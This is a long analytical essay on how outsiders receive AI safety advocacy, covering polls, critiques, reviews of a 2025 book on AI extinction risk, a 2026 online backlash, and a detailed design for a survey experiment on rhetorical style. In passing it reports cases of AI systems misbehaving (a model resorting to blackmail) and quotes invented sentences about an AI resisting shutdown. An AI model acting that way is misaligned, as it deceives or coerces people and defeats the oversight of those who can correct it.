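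Respondents who had never heard of effective altruism read a short description of it that listed artificial intelligence among the risks the movement tries to reduce. Fifty-seven per cent reacted positively, 36 per cent neutrally and 7 per cent negatively. More Democrats than Republicans liked the idea (67 against 50 per cent).

Americans have also formed views on AI with little influence from the movement. When Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 adults in April 2023, 70 per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI and 51 per cent supported a pause on some research. But 72 per cent worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and only 4 per cent named it as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42 per cent for nuclear war.

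The same poll tested indirectly whether belief in AI doom had become embarrassing. People who fear looking unhinged may hide their own view but still answer honestly about what they think others believe. About 9 per cent of respondents said that AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, while the average guess was that 18 per cent of the population thought so. Some believers may have hidden their view, but respondents could also have overestimated how worried others were.

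Rethink Priorities (2025) also showed 2,818 people statements from rival camps in the AI debate. On average, they agreed that AI poses significant danger and that bias and privacy deserve attention, and slightly disagreed with speeding AI up. The statement about bias and privacy got more support when it did not play down speculative dangers. Advocates who focus on AI's dangers and those who focus on bias and privacy have often disparaged each other, but the public seems not to see the two causes as opposed.

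### Names and framings

Rethink Priorities also tested what to call the work in three pilot studies published on the EA Forum. In the first, about 1,400 Americans rated how much they liked a movement for each of eight causes. A random half read a moderate description of each cause, and the rest read a more controversial one. For AI, the moderate description was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the more controversial one was about threats that could lead to human extinction.

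People generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but how much less depended on the cause. Rethink Priorities identified factory farming and digital minds, but not AI, as the causes where wording made a large difference. For pandemics, the two descriptions did equally well although one mentioned "the destruction of humanity", so apocalyptic language evidently does not put people off every cause. But the descriptions were only a sentence long and differed in content as well as tone, so they only roughly test the complaint about LessWrong.

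The second study, with about 2,100 Americans, compared names. "Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had identical descriptions. People liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" fairly well with or without the description. They did not much like "existential security", and they liked "longtermism", the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority, least of all. An earlier Rethink Priorities test, discussed in *Long-termism vs existential risk*, had also found "global catastrophic risk" more appealing than "existential risk". In the third study, about 1,200 British adults put AI safety in the top group and longtermism last. Rethink Priorities estimated that around 70 per cent would choose even the second least popular idea over longtermism.

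These results support a narrow version of the complaint about jargon, which is that some of the community's favourite terms do worse than plainer ones without adding meaning. The results don't suggest that the public is put off by AI safety as a cause.

Before publishing, Rethink Priorities let people bet on six of the results on the prediction site Manifold. Bettors favoured the wrong answer on four of them, and underestimated how well AI safety would do compared with effective giving and pandemic preparedness. This is some reason to doubt confident guesses about what will put the public off.

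### In Washington and Silicon Valley

The evidence about influential people is mostly anecdotal. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article that urges the field to court ordinary voters, repeats a former Biden official's account of how people on each coast see effective altruists. According to the official, people in Silicon Valley see them as only a step to the right of the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they "are the devil". Akshyae Singh, who trains video makers to explain AI safety, says people everywhere else ask "Who are you guys?"

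The first two descriptions contradict each other, which suggests that listeners were judging the movement by the politics they assumed it had. A calmer essay would not do much to change that judgment.

Insiders are more specific. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 specialists a standard list of questions. According to Transformer, their main complaints about their own community were that it argued too theoretically and was too insular. Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, said that when people's stated motives lead to the same results as a deliberate pursuit of power, outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust those motives. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, said that if the founders of the three biggest oil companies were all deeply worried about the climate, anyone would suspect that something had gone wrong.

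Both men were talking about conduct. A movement will look odd, however well it writes, if it warns about a technology that its friends and former members are building. Bostrom's book, for example, was one of the reasons OpenAI's founders started the company.

Style did matter in the case of John Sherman, a Baltimore video producer who knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's harshest article, in *TIME*. It led him to become a campaigner, and the Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement. A little over two weeks later, he and the center, which cared about its reputation, parted ways over clips in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and burn them down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that a public which understood the danger would want to shut the work down.

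People in the field disagree about whose support to seek. The commentator Anton Leicht thinks the field's best assets are its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and fears that a clumsy popular movement would ruin both. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will write AI laws anyway and will listen to whoever turns up in large numbers. Turnout has been low so far. A protest in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. One sign demanded a pause from anyone not "consistently candid". Few passers-by probably understood this allusion to the OpenAI board's reason for dismissing Altman in 2023.

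### Academic studies of the community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published the main sociological account of the AI safety community, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, in 2024. They asked how the community maintains itself through its social, intellectual and organisational habits. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge, and they examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

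*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the method used by Ahmed and colleagues as ethnography, in which researchers observe a group's practices closely. It highlights their findings on close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and the risk that everyone ends up thinking alike. An ethnography like this can explain why a newcomer finds the forums hard to follow, but it can't show how many newcomers leave or what officials think of the people who stay, because the researchers were studying the community and not its audience.

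Outsiders' jargon can also trouble LessWrong readers. When someone posted the paper's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, a member replied that the text was fairly hard to read and that they could not find the main point.

Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms of AI systems, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a much more hostile argument the same year. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are movements that hope to transform humanity through technology, and Rationalism is LessWrong's own tradition. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build artificial general intelligence to these ideas, which they trace in turn to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they also argue that the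 movement to build such systems uses the language of "safety" to escape accountability.

Gebru and Torres's work is intellectual history based on connections between texts and people, and they did not survey outsiders. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative, since it covers only a loosely connected group of beliefs. The question is fair, because the label groups people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible with people who want to ban it.

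The argument is better treated as part of the field's reputation than as a measurement of it. In *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, Wallens (2026) uses the acronym to explain why readers should distrust AI workers and executives who warn of extinction. She traces part of Rationalism's notoriety to a long Harry Potter fan fiction by Yudkowsky. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot reads the same warnings as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties. A reader who accepts either view will discount later warnings before hearing the arguments for them.

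Researchers who know the field through its journals may associate it with narrow engineering rather than prophecy. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 peer-reviewed safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Nearly three quarters were about looking inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave, and almost none dealt with the catastrophes the field warns the public about. The paper's criticism is that safety researchers hardly ever study people, which only about 1 per cent of the papers did.

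### How reviewers received the 2025 book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave outsiders a single text to judge. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote one of the most hostile reviews, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They are not neutral, because they founded the company Mechanize and, as they say at the start of the review, their critics say their work is about to destroy the world. Their objections are still detailed.

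Barnett and colleagues argue that Yudkowsky and Soares offer almost no evidence that present training methods produce AIs with alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of bad behaviour by real systems, such as a model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that turned antisemitic. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are familiar human behaviours, and that most chatbots rarely behave that way. They also reject the comparison with evolution, because evolution can only adjust a genome, which holds little of what an animal later learns, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. They think training is more like raising a child, and say that people raised to believe moneylending is wrong generally do believe it.

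Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers must get a superintelligence right the first time. Barnett and colleagues' other main objection is that AIs will pass through many stages between harmless and all-powerful, and that developers can find and fix problems at each stage, as makers of cars and aircraft did.

Readers on the EA Forum answered some of this. One argued that certain dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, so people who demand evidence now are asking for something that can't yet exist. The same reader added that when researchers do produce a worrying example, sceptics call it contrived. Another thought the dispute over alien motives was irrelevant, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. But a commenter who had heard Yudkowsky and Soares only on podcasts also wished they would rely more on evidence.

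In their review, Barnett and colleagues also complain about the book's presentation. Nearly every chapter opens with a parable or consists of one, which they say makes the premises hard to find and a reply hard to write. The parables make the book easier for general readers but seem to irritate a different audience.

*We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball's October 2026 essay in *Prospect*, mentions Yudkowsky and Soares's book only briefly, as a summary of their "terrified (and some say terrifying)" view. Ball objects to the people telling the story of doom. He thinks the AI industry has imposed it on everyone else because it flatters the clever men whose creation is supposed to be so dangerous. That charge fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly, since they want governments to stop the industry's main project.

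| Objection | Who makes it | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems misbehave in human ways, not alien ones | Barnett and colleagues | Substance | Evidence about AI motives |
| Developers can fix problems at each stage | Barnett and colleagues | Substance | A reason to expect a sudden jump in power |
| The theory makes no predictions that could fail | Barnett and colleagues | Substance | Predictions stated in advance |
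| Parables hide the premises | Barnett and colleagues | Presentation | The same argument set out plainly |
| The story of doom comes from the AI industry | Ball | Messenger | A speaker with no ties to the industry |

The harshest-sounding phrase in the Mechanize review, that the book is closer to theology than to science, fits more than one of these categories. Barnett and colleagues say they are referring to the book's method of reasoning at length about idealised beings that nobody can test, and they call it unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares simply as religious leaders. They object to the book's certainty because they find the evidence weak, not because they find certainty rude.

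Shanahan's endorsement showed that sympathetic readers could doubt the substance too. Endorsers and hostile founders don't represent readers in general, but their most detailed objections would still apply after a complete rewrite in a gentler voice.

### The campaign of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By late September his thread had 173 million views. Polling by Blue Rose Research suggested that AI's prominence in the public's mind rose more in one week than it had over the previous year.

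Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts attacking AI safety advocates and identify dozens of accounts spreading them. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left", some targeted METR, and others said that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine had circulated earlier, but each spiked after Coxon's resignation and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for a slower pace.

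Johnston attributes much of the activity to an overlapping network of accounts with ties to the AI industry, political operatives and the White House. He names the industry-linked advocacy groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and around the same time President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax.

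Johnston is an advocate for AI safety, and his method supports only part of his conclusion. He searched for accounts that pushed the attacks, so he could show that industry-linked accounts took part, but not what share of all criticism came from them. Some of the busiest critics, as he acknowledges, had no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left dismissed the warnings as industry hype. A simultaneous spike may mean that people coordinated or that they had all read the same viral thread. He also grants that well-funded groups promote the warnings and deserve scepticism too. He bases his claim that the effort is working on how politicians have behaved, and cites no poll of what the public thinks of safety advocates.

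Opponents had motives and money. In 2021, *AI Risk Skepticism* recorded a view among some AI researchers that public talk of risk would threaten their funding and bring regulation. By spring 2026, Leading the Future had reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer.

Commenters on LessWrong were already reporting an impression of cultishness, or warning of it, in 2022 and 2023, so the movement's opponents did not invent the charge. Some of their material came from the movement itself, including its private vocabulary and its ties to Bankman-Fried, though the opponents chose when to use it and how widely to spread it.

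Coxon's posts are the best reason to doubt that better wording would have prevented the attacks. He had worked for the companies he criticised, and he wrote in plain English, without log odds or parables. Critics responded by connecting people like him to effective altruism. If they will do that to anyone whose warning succeeds, then a bad reputation comes partly from being heard, and a researcher who finds that the public distrusts safety advocates in late 2026 can't assume that the advocates' style is the cause.

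### When the companies give the warning

The field's reputation is even harder to judge because of who now gives the warnings. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all endorsed finding ways to pace development of the most advanced AI, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had backed the same idea in July, as Johnston reports. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable", and his interviewer replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

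These speakers have the expertise that source credibility theory calls for, but they also have something to gain. Ball cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to news coverage treating people inside the industry as the experts on its dangers. Wallens asks why companies that expect extinction don't shut their systems down. That is a good question for chief executives, but Yudkowsky and Soares can easily answer that they propose a shutdown. Wallens also says that those who give the warnings can't explain how an AI would kill everyone, though a third of the 2025 book is a story about how it could happen.

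Outsiders who lump all these speakers together may therefore reject Yudkowsky because they distrust Altman, or take Yudkowsky more seriously because Hinton agrees with him. Answers to a question about "people who warn that AI could kill everyone" would mix the two reactions and depend on whom respondents had in mind. In early 2025, 18 per cent of Americans recognised Altman's name, at least nine times as many as recognised Bostrom's.

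## A study that would answer the question

An experiment could give some people a warning in LessWrong's own words and others the same warning in different words. No published study appears to have done this, but it is feasible, and social scientists have already worked out most of the methods. The hard parts are writing a second version that differs only in style and finding enough readers.

### What to estimate

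A study's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to measure. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article on sociological method, recommends stating it precisely, because otherwise it is unclear how the statistics bear on the theory. For the complaint about LessWrong, the estimand is the average difference in a named audience's receptivity after reading a LessWrong passage rather than the same claim in different words.

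Invented figures show why the second wording is essential. Suppose three groups rate their support for an AI treaty from 0 to 100.

| Group | Average support if the style does harm | Average support if the claim does harm |
|---|---|---|
| No text | 50 | 50 |
| Reworded warning | 56 | 47 |
| LessWrong's wording | 53 | 47 |

The study needs the reworded warning to separate dislike of the tone from dislike of the claim. A researcher who left it out and compared LessWrong's wording only with no text would find a gain of 3 points in the first case and might call the style harmless, although a gentler text would have gained twice as much. In the second case, the researcher would find a loss of 3 points and might blame the style, although a gentler text would have lost just as much.

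*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes an inherent difficulty with this method. Researchers can randomly assign whole texts, but they usually want to know the effect of some feature of the texts, such as certainty, which they can't assign directly. Companies that test two versions of an advert avoid this problem because they only need to find the more effective version, but anyone advising LessWrong's writers has to know why one text worked better than another.

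### Choosing the passages

Researchers should commit in advance to a rule for choosing passages, because a critic would probably choose the 2022 post on dying with dignity and a defender might choose the calm opening of the 2025 book. For example, they could list all LessWrong posts on AI risk since 2022, rank them by the number of links from other websites, draw 30 at random from the top 300, and take from each the first 300 words that state the danger. The ranking matters because most posts on the forum are technical and few outsiders will ever see them.

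Methodologists disagree about how many texts an experiment needs. Simonsohn (2025) argues in *Stimulus Plots* that five to ten carefully chosen texts can be more than enough, because the purpose of using several is to find out whether they work for the supposed reason. He reanalysed an experiment with 20 pairs of short stories about people who had done something wrong in secret. On average, respondents found it more acceptable to reveal the secret if the act was intentional, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspected that respondents wanted to get the man help rather than punish him.

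*Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends sampling texts or pictures by the same standards used to sample participants, and drawing new ones for each replication. According to *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs*, recent simulations suggest that researchers may need more than 100 items to detect small effects. Responding to that many would exhaust anyone, so a planned missingness design shows each person only a few.

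Simonsohn's advice suits a test of whether jargon can put people off at all. But the complaint is about LessWrong's writing in general, and testing that takes more than a handful of texts. If the effect of the style varied between passages with a standard deviation of 0.15, a study of eight passages would have a margin of error of about 0.10 from the choice of passages alone, even with a million readers. Thirty passages would cut that to about 0.05.

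### Writing the second version

Hou and colleagues offer the best model for the rewriting. They followed two explicit rules to make AI sound less human. They replaced verbs associated with human activity, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it, and they described AI as a tool that people use. They also tried to preserve the meaning and keep the text readable. Because the rules are explicit, other researchers can repeat the edits or dispute them.

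Each part of LessWrong's rhetoric would need its own rule. The sentences below are invented.

| Feature | Version in the forum's manner | Reworded version | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "Obviously AI will kill us. I'd say 95 per cent, and no serious person could doubt it." | "I put the chance that AI will kill us at 95 per cent, though I could be wrong." | The probability |
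| Fear | "You will watch your children die, and then you will die." | "Nobody would survive, and that includes children." | Who dies |
| Jargon | "Instrumental convergence implies that it will resist shutdown." | "Almost any goal would give it a reason to resist shutdown." | The reason given |
| Force | "Send bombers to flatten any data centre that breaks the treaty." | "Enforce the treaty, by air strikes on data centres if all else fails." | The means of enforcement |

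Certainty is the hardest of these to isolate, because a stated probability is part of the claim. Readers who prefer "AI might kill everyone" to "AI will kill everyone" may just agree with the weaker claim. The rule in the table therefore keeps the 95 per cent and changes only how much doubt the writer admits. Researchers could also compare 95 per cent with 30 per cent, but they should report the result as the effect of changing the claim.

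The force example has a similar problem. If the reworded version left out air strikes, readers would be judging a milder policy. Many of them may object to the original policy in any wording, and the experiment should be able to show that.

Four features, each in one of two forms, make 16 versions of every passage. A study that includes every combination has a factorial design. Every reader contributes to the estimate for every feature, so testing four features takes no more readers than testing one. To find the effect of jargon, researchers compare the half of the readers who saw jargon with the half who did not, averaging over the other three features. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* calls this difference the average marginal component effect.

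But critics usually have all four features in mind together. With equal groups, only one reader in 16 would see a passage with all four, and one in 16 would see a passage with none. Researchers should assign extra readers to those two versions to compare them directly.

### Checking that only the manner changed

Thirty passages in 16 versions each make 480 texts, so researchers would probably want a language model to write them. But *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) raises the concern that changing one feature of a text can also change its topic and meaning. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses a model's internal representations to alter a chosen feature, and concedes that such edits are rarely "surgical".

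Software can catch some editing mistakes. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) uses the example of online comments with and without swear words. The two groups differ in other ways too, so comparing them would be misleading. Instead, researchers can have an AI system remove only the swearing from the original comments. To check the edits, they can test how well a statistical model predicts, from a numerical summary of each comment's content, whether it is an original or an edited version. If only the swearing changed, the model should do little better than chance.

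That check works less well for certainty or fear than for swearing. A detailed numerical summary of a passage will capture its tone, so the model could predict correctly even when the edit changed only the tone. A crude summary might miss a real change in the argument. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* describes the same trade-off in statistical adjustment, where adjusting for a detailed summary removes the difference under study and adjusting for a crude one leaves other differences uncontrolled.

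Another option is to use a second AI system as the judge. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) used one copy of a language model to change the language of company transcripts, and another copy to score the original and changed versions for qualities such as confidence and to flag invented figures. But two copies of one model may have the same blind spots.

Human readers should therefore make the final check, in a pilot study with people who won't take part in the main experiment. One group would write down what the author says will happen, why, and what should be done. If the answers differ between versions, the rewrite has changed the argument. Asking what the argument says is safer than asking how strong it is, because readers annoyed by the tone may also rate the logic lower. Another group would rate how certain, frightening and difficult each passage is. If the ratings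 don't differ between versions, the main experiment would be comparing two passages in the same style.

Even an edit that changes only the style of a text can change what readers assume about things the text never mentions. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) showed in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that calling an imaginary country a democracy makes respondents more likely to think it is in Europe, so a difference in their willingness to attack it may have little to do with democracy. Similarly, a passage full of jargon may lead readers to think that the author works for an AI company, or that the text wasn't meant for them.

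Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which ask about beliefs that should not differ between groups. In a LessWrong experiment, researchers could ask respondents where they think the passage first appeared and what the author does for a living. In Dafoe and colleagues' experiments, telling respondents to treat the case as abstract did not help, while stating background details helped only with those details and closely related ones. Every version should therefore include the same line giving the author's job and the date and place of publication.

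Researchers should not equalise everything, though. If a contemptuous tone makes the author seem like a crank, that impression is part of the harm critics allege, and removing it would remove the effect under study.

### Adding a speaker and a control group

The study should attribute the same passages to different authors, so that researchers can separate the effect of a passage from the effect of who is said to have written it. Few Americans recognise even Nick Bostrom, so most of the public would learn nothing from a name alone. Each passage could instead come with a short description of its author, such as "a writer who founded an online forum about rational thinking" or "a professor of computer science". For AI researchers, who know the names, the experiment could use the swap that a commenter proposed to Gates and Burns.

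Attributing words to a real person who didn't say them is deceptive. Researchers could ask several authors for permission to publish the passages under their names, or use statements that those authors have all signed. Otherwise, the researchers should use descriptions without names and tell participants afterwards what was invented.

Another group should answer the same questions without reading any text about AI. Comparing their answers with those of people who read the reworded warning would show the effect of the claim.

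### Outcomes that can disagree

A passage may raise belief in the danger while lowering trust in the author, and a single overall score would hide this. *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, a questionnaire about Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth, separates such reactions by asking different questions about support for government measures, for the activists, for their goals and for their activities. It also asks whether people find the campaigns extreme, and how likely they are to donate, join an event or sign a petition.

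An experiment on LessWrong should measure belief in the danger, the author's credibility, liking for the author and support for particular policies in the same way. It can go further on behaviour by giving people a chance to act. After the passage, participants could choose between reading the author's next page and an unrelated article of equal length, for equal pay. They could also decide whether to give some of a small bonus to an AI safety group, and see a link to a real petition. Yes-or-no outcomes like these need large groups. If 20 per cent of one group would sign the petition, researchers need about 2,600 people per group for a good chance of detecting a fall to 17 per cent in another.

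The critics' main fear is that people stop listening, and the best test of that is probably whether participants keep reading. Researchers should therefore pay participants whether or not they finish, record where each one stops, and include everyone assigned to a version in the analysis, even those who rush through it.

Question wording also matters. Graham and Coppock (2021) collected poll questions that ask people whether something changed their view, such as whether an allegation made them less likely to support a candidate, and argue that this format leads to biased conclusions. It is safer to ask people in every group for their present opinion and compare the answers. Researchers who also want a baseline for each person can ask in a separate survey a week or two earlier, when nothing suggests that a warning is coming.

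A second round several weeks later would show whether the effects last. It should include a new article by the same author, because readers who lost trust in the author may be less persuaded by what the author writes next. If a third of the participants drop out between rounds, the first round needs 50% more participants than the second.

### Sampling three audiences

The study should sample the public, AI researchers and policy staff separately, since the style could help with one group and hurt with another. Jargon might reassure researchers but confuse the public. Policy staff may care less about tone than about whether a proposal could embarrass the politician they work for. A combined average would depend mostly on how many people from each group answered.

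Online panels make the public easy to recruit, but AI researchers are scarcer. With as many respondents as the 2023 AI Impacts survey (2,778), the smallest effect that a single comparison between two groups could reliably detect would be about 0.11 standard deviations. With as many as Field had (111), it would be about 0.53. With 200 policy staff, it would be about 0.40, and even that many might be hard to find.

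One solution is to have each specialist read several passages, some in the original style and some reworded. Comparing each person's ratings of the two styles removes much of the variation between people. If a person's two ratings correlate at 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 196 people instead of 784. Each person would have to read a different passage in each style, since anyone who saw two versions of the same text would guess the purpose. An irritating passage might also affect how people rate the next one, so the order should be random.

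Researchers short of specialists could ask a language model to play them. These simulated readers could help find confusing sentences in a draft, but not estimate how many officials a passage would put off. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns that simulated answers can look realistic without showing how people would respond to a treatment. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) calls a simulated experiment an observational study. It examines simulated people who read a leading statement before answering a poll question, and records the party, race and ideology they claim to have after reading it. A new text can change who the model is imitating as well as what that person thinks.

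### How many people

Sample size depends on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect. They usually accept a 5 per cent chance of announcing an effect when there is none (a two-sided test, which looks for gains and losses alike) and ask for 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that exists. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is then about

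15.7 ÷ *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The figure 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 coming from the 5 per cent test and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. An effect of 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group, and an effect of 0.2 takes about 390. Halving the effect quadruples the sample.

The same formula gives the smallest effect that a study of a given size can reliably detect. With groups of 300, about the size of those in Roniger's experiment, that is about 0.23 standard deviations. If LessWrong's style put outsiders off by 0.1 standard deviations, a study of that size would usually miss the effect.

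Testing whether the style matters more for some speakers than for others takes far more people than testing the effect of style alone. Suppose the experiment has two wordings and two authors, a forum writer and a professor. Researchers measure the effect of the wording under each author's name and subtract one effect from the other. The difference, called the interaction, combines the errors of four averages instead of two. Detecting an interaction of 0.1 therefore takes about 3,140 people in each of the four groups, or about 12,560 in all, while detecting an effect of the same size for wording alone takes about 3,140 in total.

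Interactions are often smaller than the effects that produce them. If the style lowers the forum writer's score by 0.1 and the professor's by 0.05, the interaction is 0.05, and the study needs about 50,000 people to detect it. Most research teams should settle for estimating the average effects of the wording and the speaker, and admit that they can't say much about how the two interact.

These figures also assume one main outcome. Four features, five outcomes and three audiences allow 60 possible tests, and about three would come out significant by luck even if nothing had any effect. Researchers should register one primary comparison before collecting data. A sensible choice would be to compare people's willingness to read on after seeing the full LessWrong version or the fully reworded one.

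### When the answer is "no effect"

Defenders of the forum who want to show that its style does no harm need more than a non-significant difference. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) reports that a search of one psychology journal found the words "no effect" in 108 articles. In almost all of them, the researchers had merely failed to find a significant difference.

Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, shows how little a small study can rule out. He repeated an experiment in which a violent group had raised support for a peaceful one, known as the radical flank effect, by about 0.5 standard deviations. In his sample of 127 people the difference was 0.03, although participants clearly noticed the violence. The 95 per cent interval, calculated from his figures, runs from about −0.32 to 0.38. This is good evidence against an effect as large as the original, but a moderate effect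 in either direction is still possible.

Researchers can use an equivalence test to check whether any difference between the two texts is too small to matter, rather than whether a difference exists. They first choose the smallest difference that would matter, say 0.1 standard deviations. They then test whether the data rule out a loss of 0.1 or more, and separately whether they rule out a gain of 0.1 or more. If the data rule out both, the texts count as equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1.

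| Size of difference (standard deviations) | People per group to detect it | People per group to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 1,713 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 429 |

The figures in the last column come from Lakens and assume 80 per cent power and a true difference of zero. Suppose a study with 1,713 people per group found that LessWrong's wording did 0.03 worse. The 90 per cent interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.03, so the researchers could rule out a harm of 0.1 or more. If they found a difference of −0.08, the interval would run from about −0.14 to −0.02. That would be evidence of some harm, but they could not say whether it was large enough to matter.

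A defender who claims only that the style does no serious harm needs one of the two tests, the one that checks for a loss. With a limit of 0.1, that test needs about 1,240 people per group.

The study's conclusion depends on the limit, and researchers have to justify it before they see the results. Doctors have a standard for back pain. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, patients begin to say that they feel slightly better when their pain falls by 9 points on a 100-point scale. Persuasion has no such standard. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 43-country study, used a limit of 0.1 because its researchers found no clear basis for another figure.

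For AI warnings, it would be better to base the limit for a negligible loss on how much support the warning gains. If a reworded passage raises support for a treaty by 0.2 standard deviations, a loss of 0.1 would cancel half of that gain, and few campaigners would call that negligible. They might want a limit of 0.05, which would require nearly 7,000 people per group.

A useful first study could still be fairly small, with three groups of 1,713 people: one given no text, one given reworded warnings and one given the original passages. The total of 5,139 is less than half the number in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments. The study would provide the missing comparison between the original and reworded warnings, but it would not show which feature of the style was responsible for any difference, or whether the speaker mattered.

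### Losses behind an average

Suppose that after a warning, 30 per cent of readers raise their support for a treaty by 10 points, 10 per cent lower it by 20 and the rest don't change. Average support rises by 0.3 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 1 point. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points, that is an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. A study with 1,570 people per group would probably find no significant difference, even though support had fallen sharply among one reader in ten.

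Researchers should therefore report how many people's scores rose and how many fell, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* does. At the talk it covers, 31 people became more confident in their estimate of the risk and 7 became less confident. The average rise of 0.3 points on a five-point scale would not show that some people's confidence fell.

Some people's answers will fall whichever version they read, because people answer the same question differently on different days. The comparison group shows how much of this to expect. If 10 per cent of those who read LessWrong's wording fall by 20 points or more, and only 4 per cent of those who read the reworded version do, the style probably accounts for the difference of 6 percentage points. Detecting a gap that large would take about 280 people per group. Detecting a gap between 6 and 4 per cent would take about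 1,860 per group.

Researchers can look for groups in which the text puts many readers off, though no experiment can identify the particular readers who would have stayed friendly if they had seen the other text. They should name a few groups in advance, such as people with little trust in technology companies or people who work in AI, because anyone who checks enough groups will eventually find one that looks less friendly by chance.

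Averaging across passages can also hide large differences between them. Simonsohn reanalysed a study in which students chose partners for a task from photographs of people in open or closed poses. On average, the pose made almost no difference to how often they picked Black partners (23 and 22 per cent). But they picked one man 47 per cent of the time in a closed pose and 13 per cent in an open one, and the pose had a significant effect for about half of the photographs. If half of LessWrong's passages won readers over and half drove them away, the average effect could be zero, and the useful finding would be which passages did which. Simonsohn recommends plotting the result for each text separately, along with the spread that chance alone would produce.

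### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Unlike outsiders in daily life, people in a survey experiment agree to read whatever they receive. Several other methods get closer to ordinary reading, but each allows the researcher less control.

If a dramatic event occurs while a survey is under way, researchers can compare people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández illustrate the method in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design* with the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, which took place during the European Social Survey. Anyone whose AI poll was under way on 10 April 2026 could study the firebombing of Altman's home in the same way.

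The method assumes that nothing else made the answers differ between the two periods. In Altman's case, the profile in *The New Yorker*, the campaign groups' condemnations and the general rise in awareness of AI risk could all have moved opinion too. The method also assumes that the people interviewed later resemble those interviewed earlier. They may not, because interviewers often finish one region before starting the next, and people who are hard to reach tend to answer late.

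The standard analysis of surveys interrupted by an unexpected event often finds effects that don't exist. *Type I Error Inflation in Unexpected Event During Survey Designs* (Frese, 2026) reports more than 42 million placebo tests, on surveys from 40 countries, in which there should have been no effect. The analysis found an effect more than twice as often as the 5 per cent expected by chance, mainly because the mix of respondents changed during the survey and opinions were already drifting. *The Longitudinal Unexpected Event during Survey Design* (Bargsted, 2025) explores combining the method with panel data, in which the same people answer more than once. That should help with the changing mix of respondents, but it wouldn't separate the event's effect from that of other news in the same week.

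A book launch is a poor choice of event because the publisher announces the date and can time it to suit the news. A more basic problem is that this kind of survey measures the effect of an event, so it could show whether an attack damaged trust in AI safety groups but would provide very little evidence on whether gentler wording would do better.

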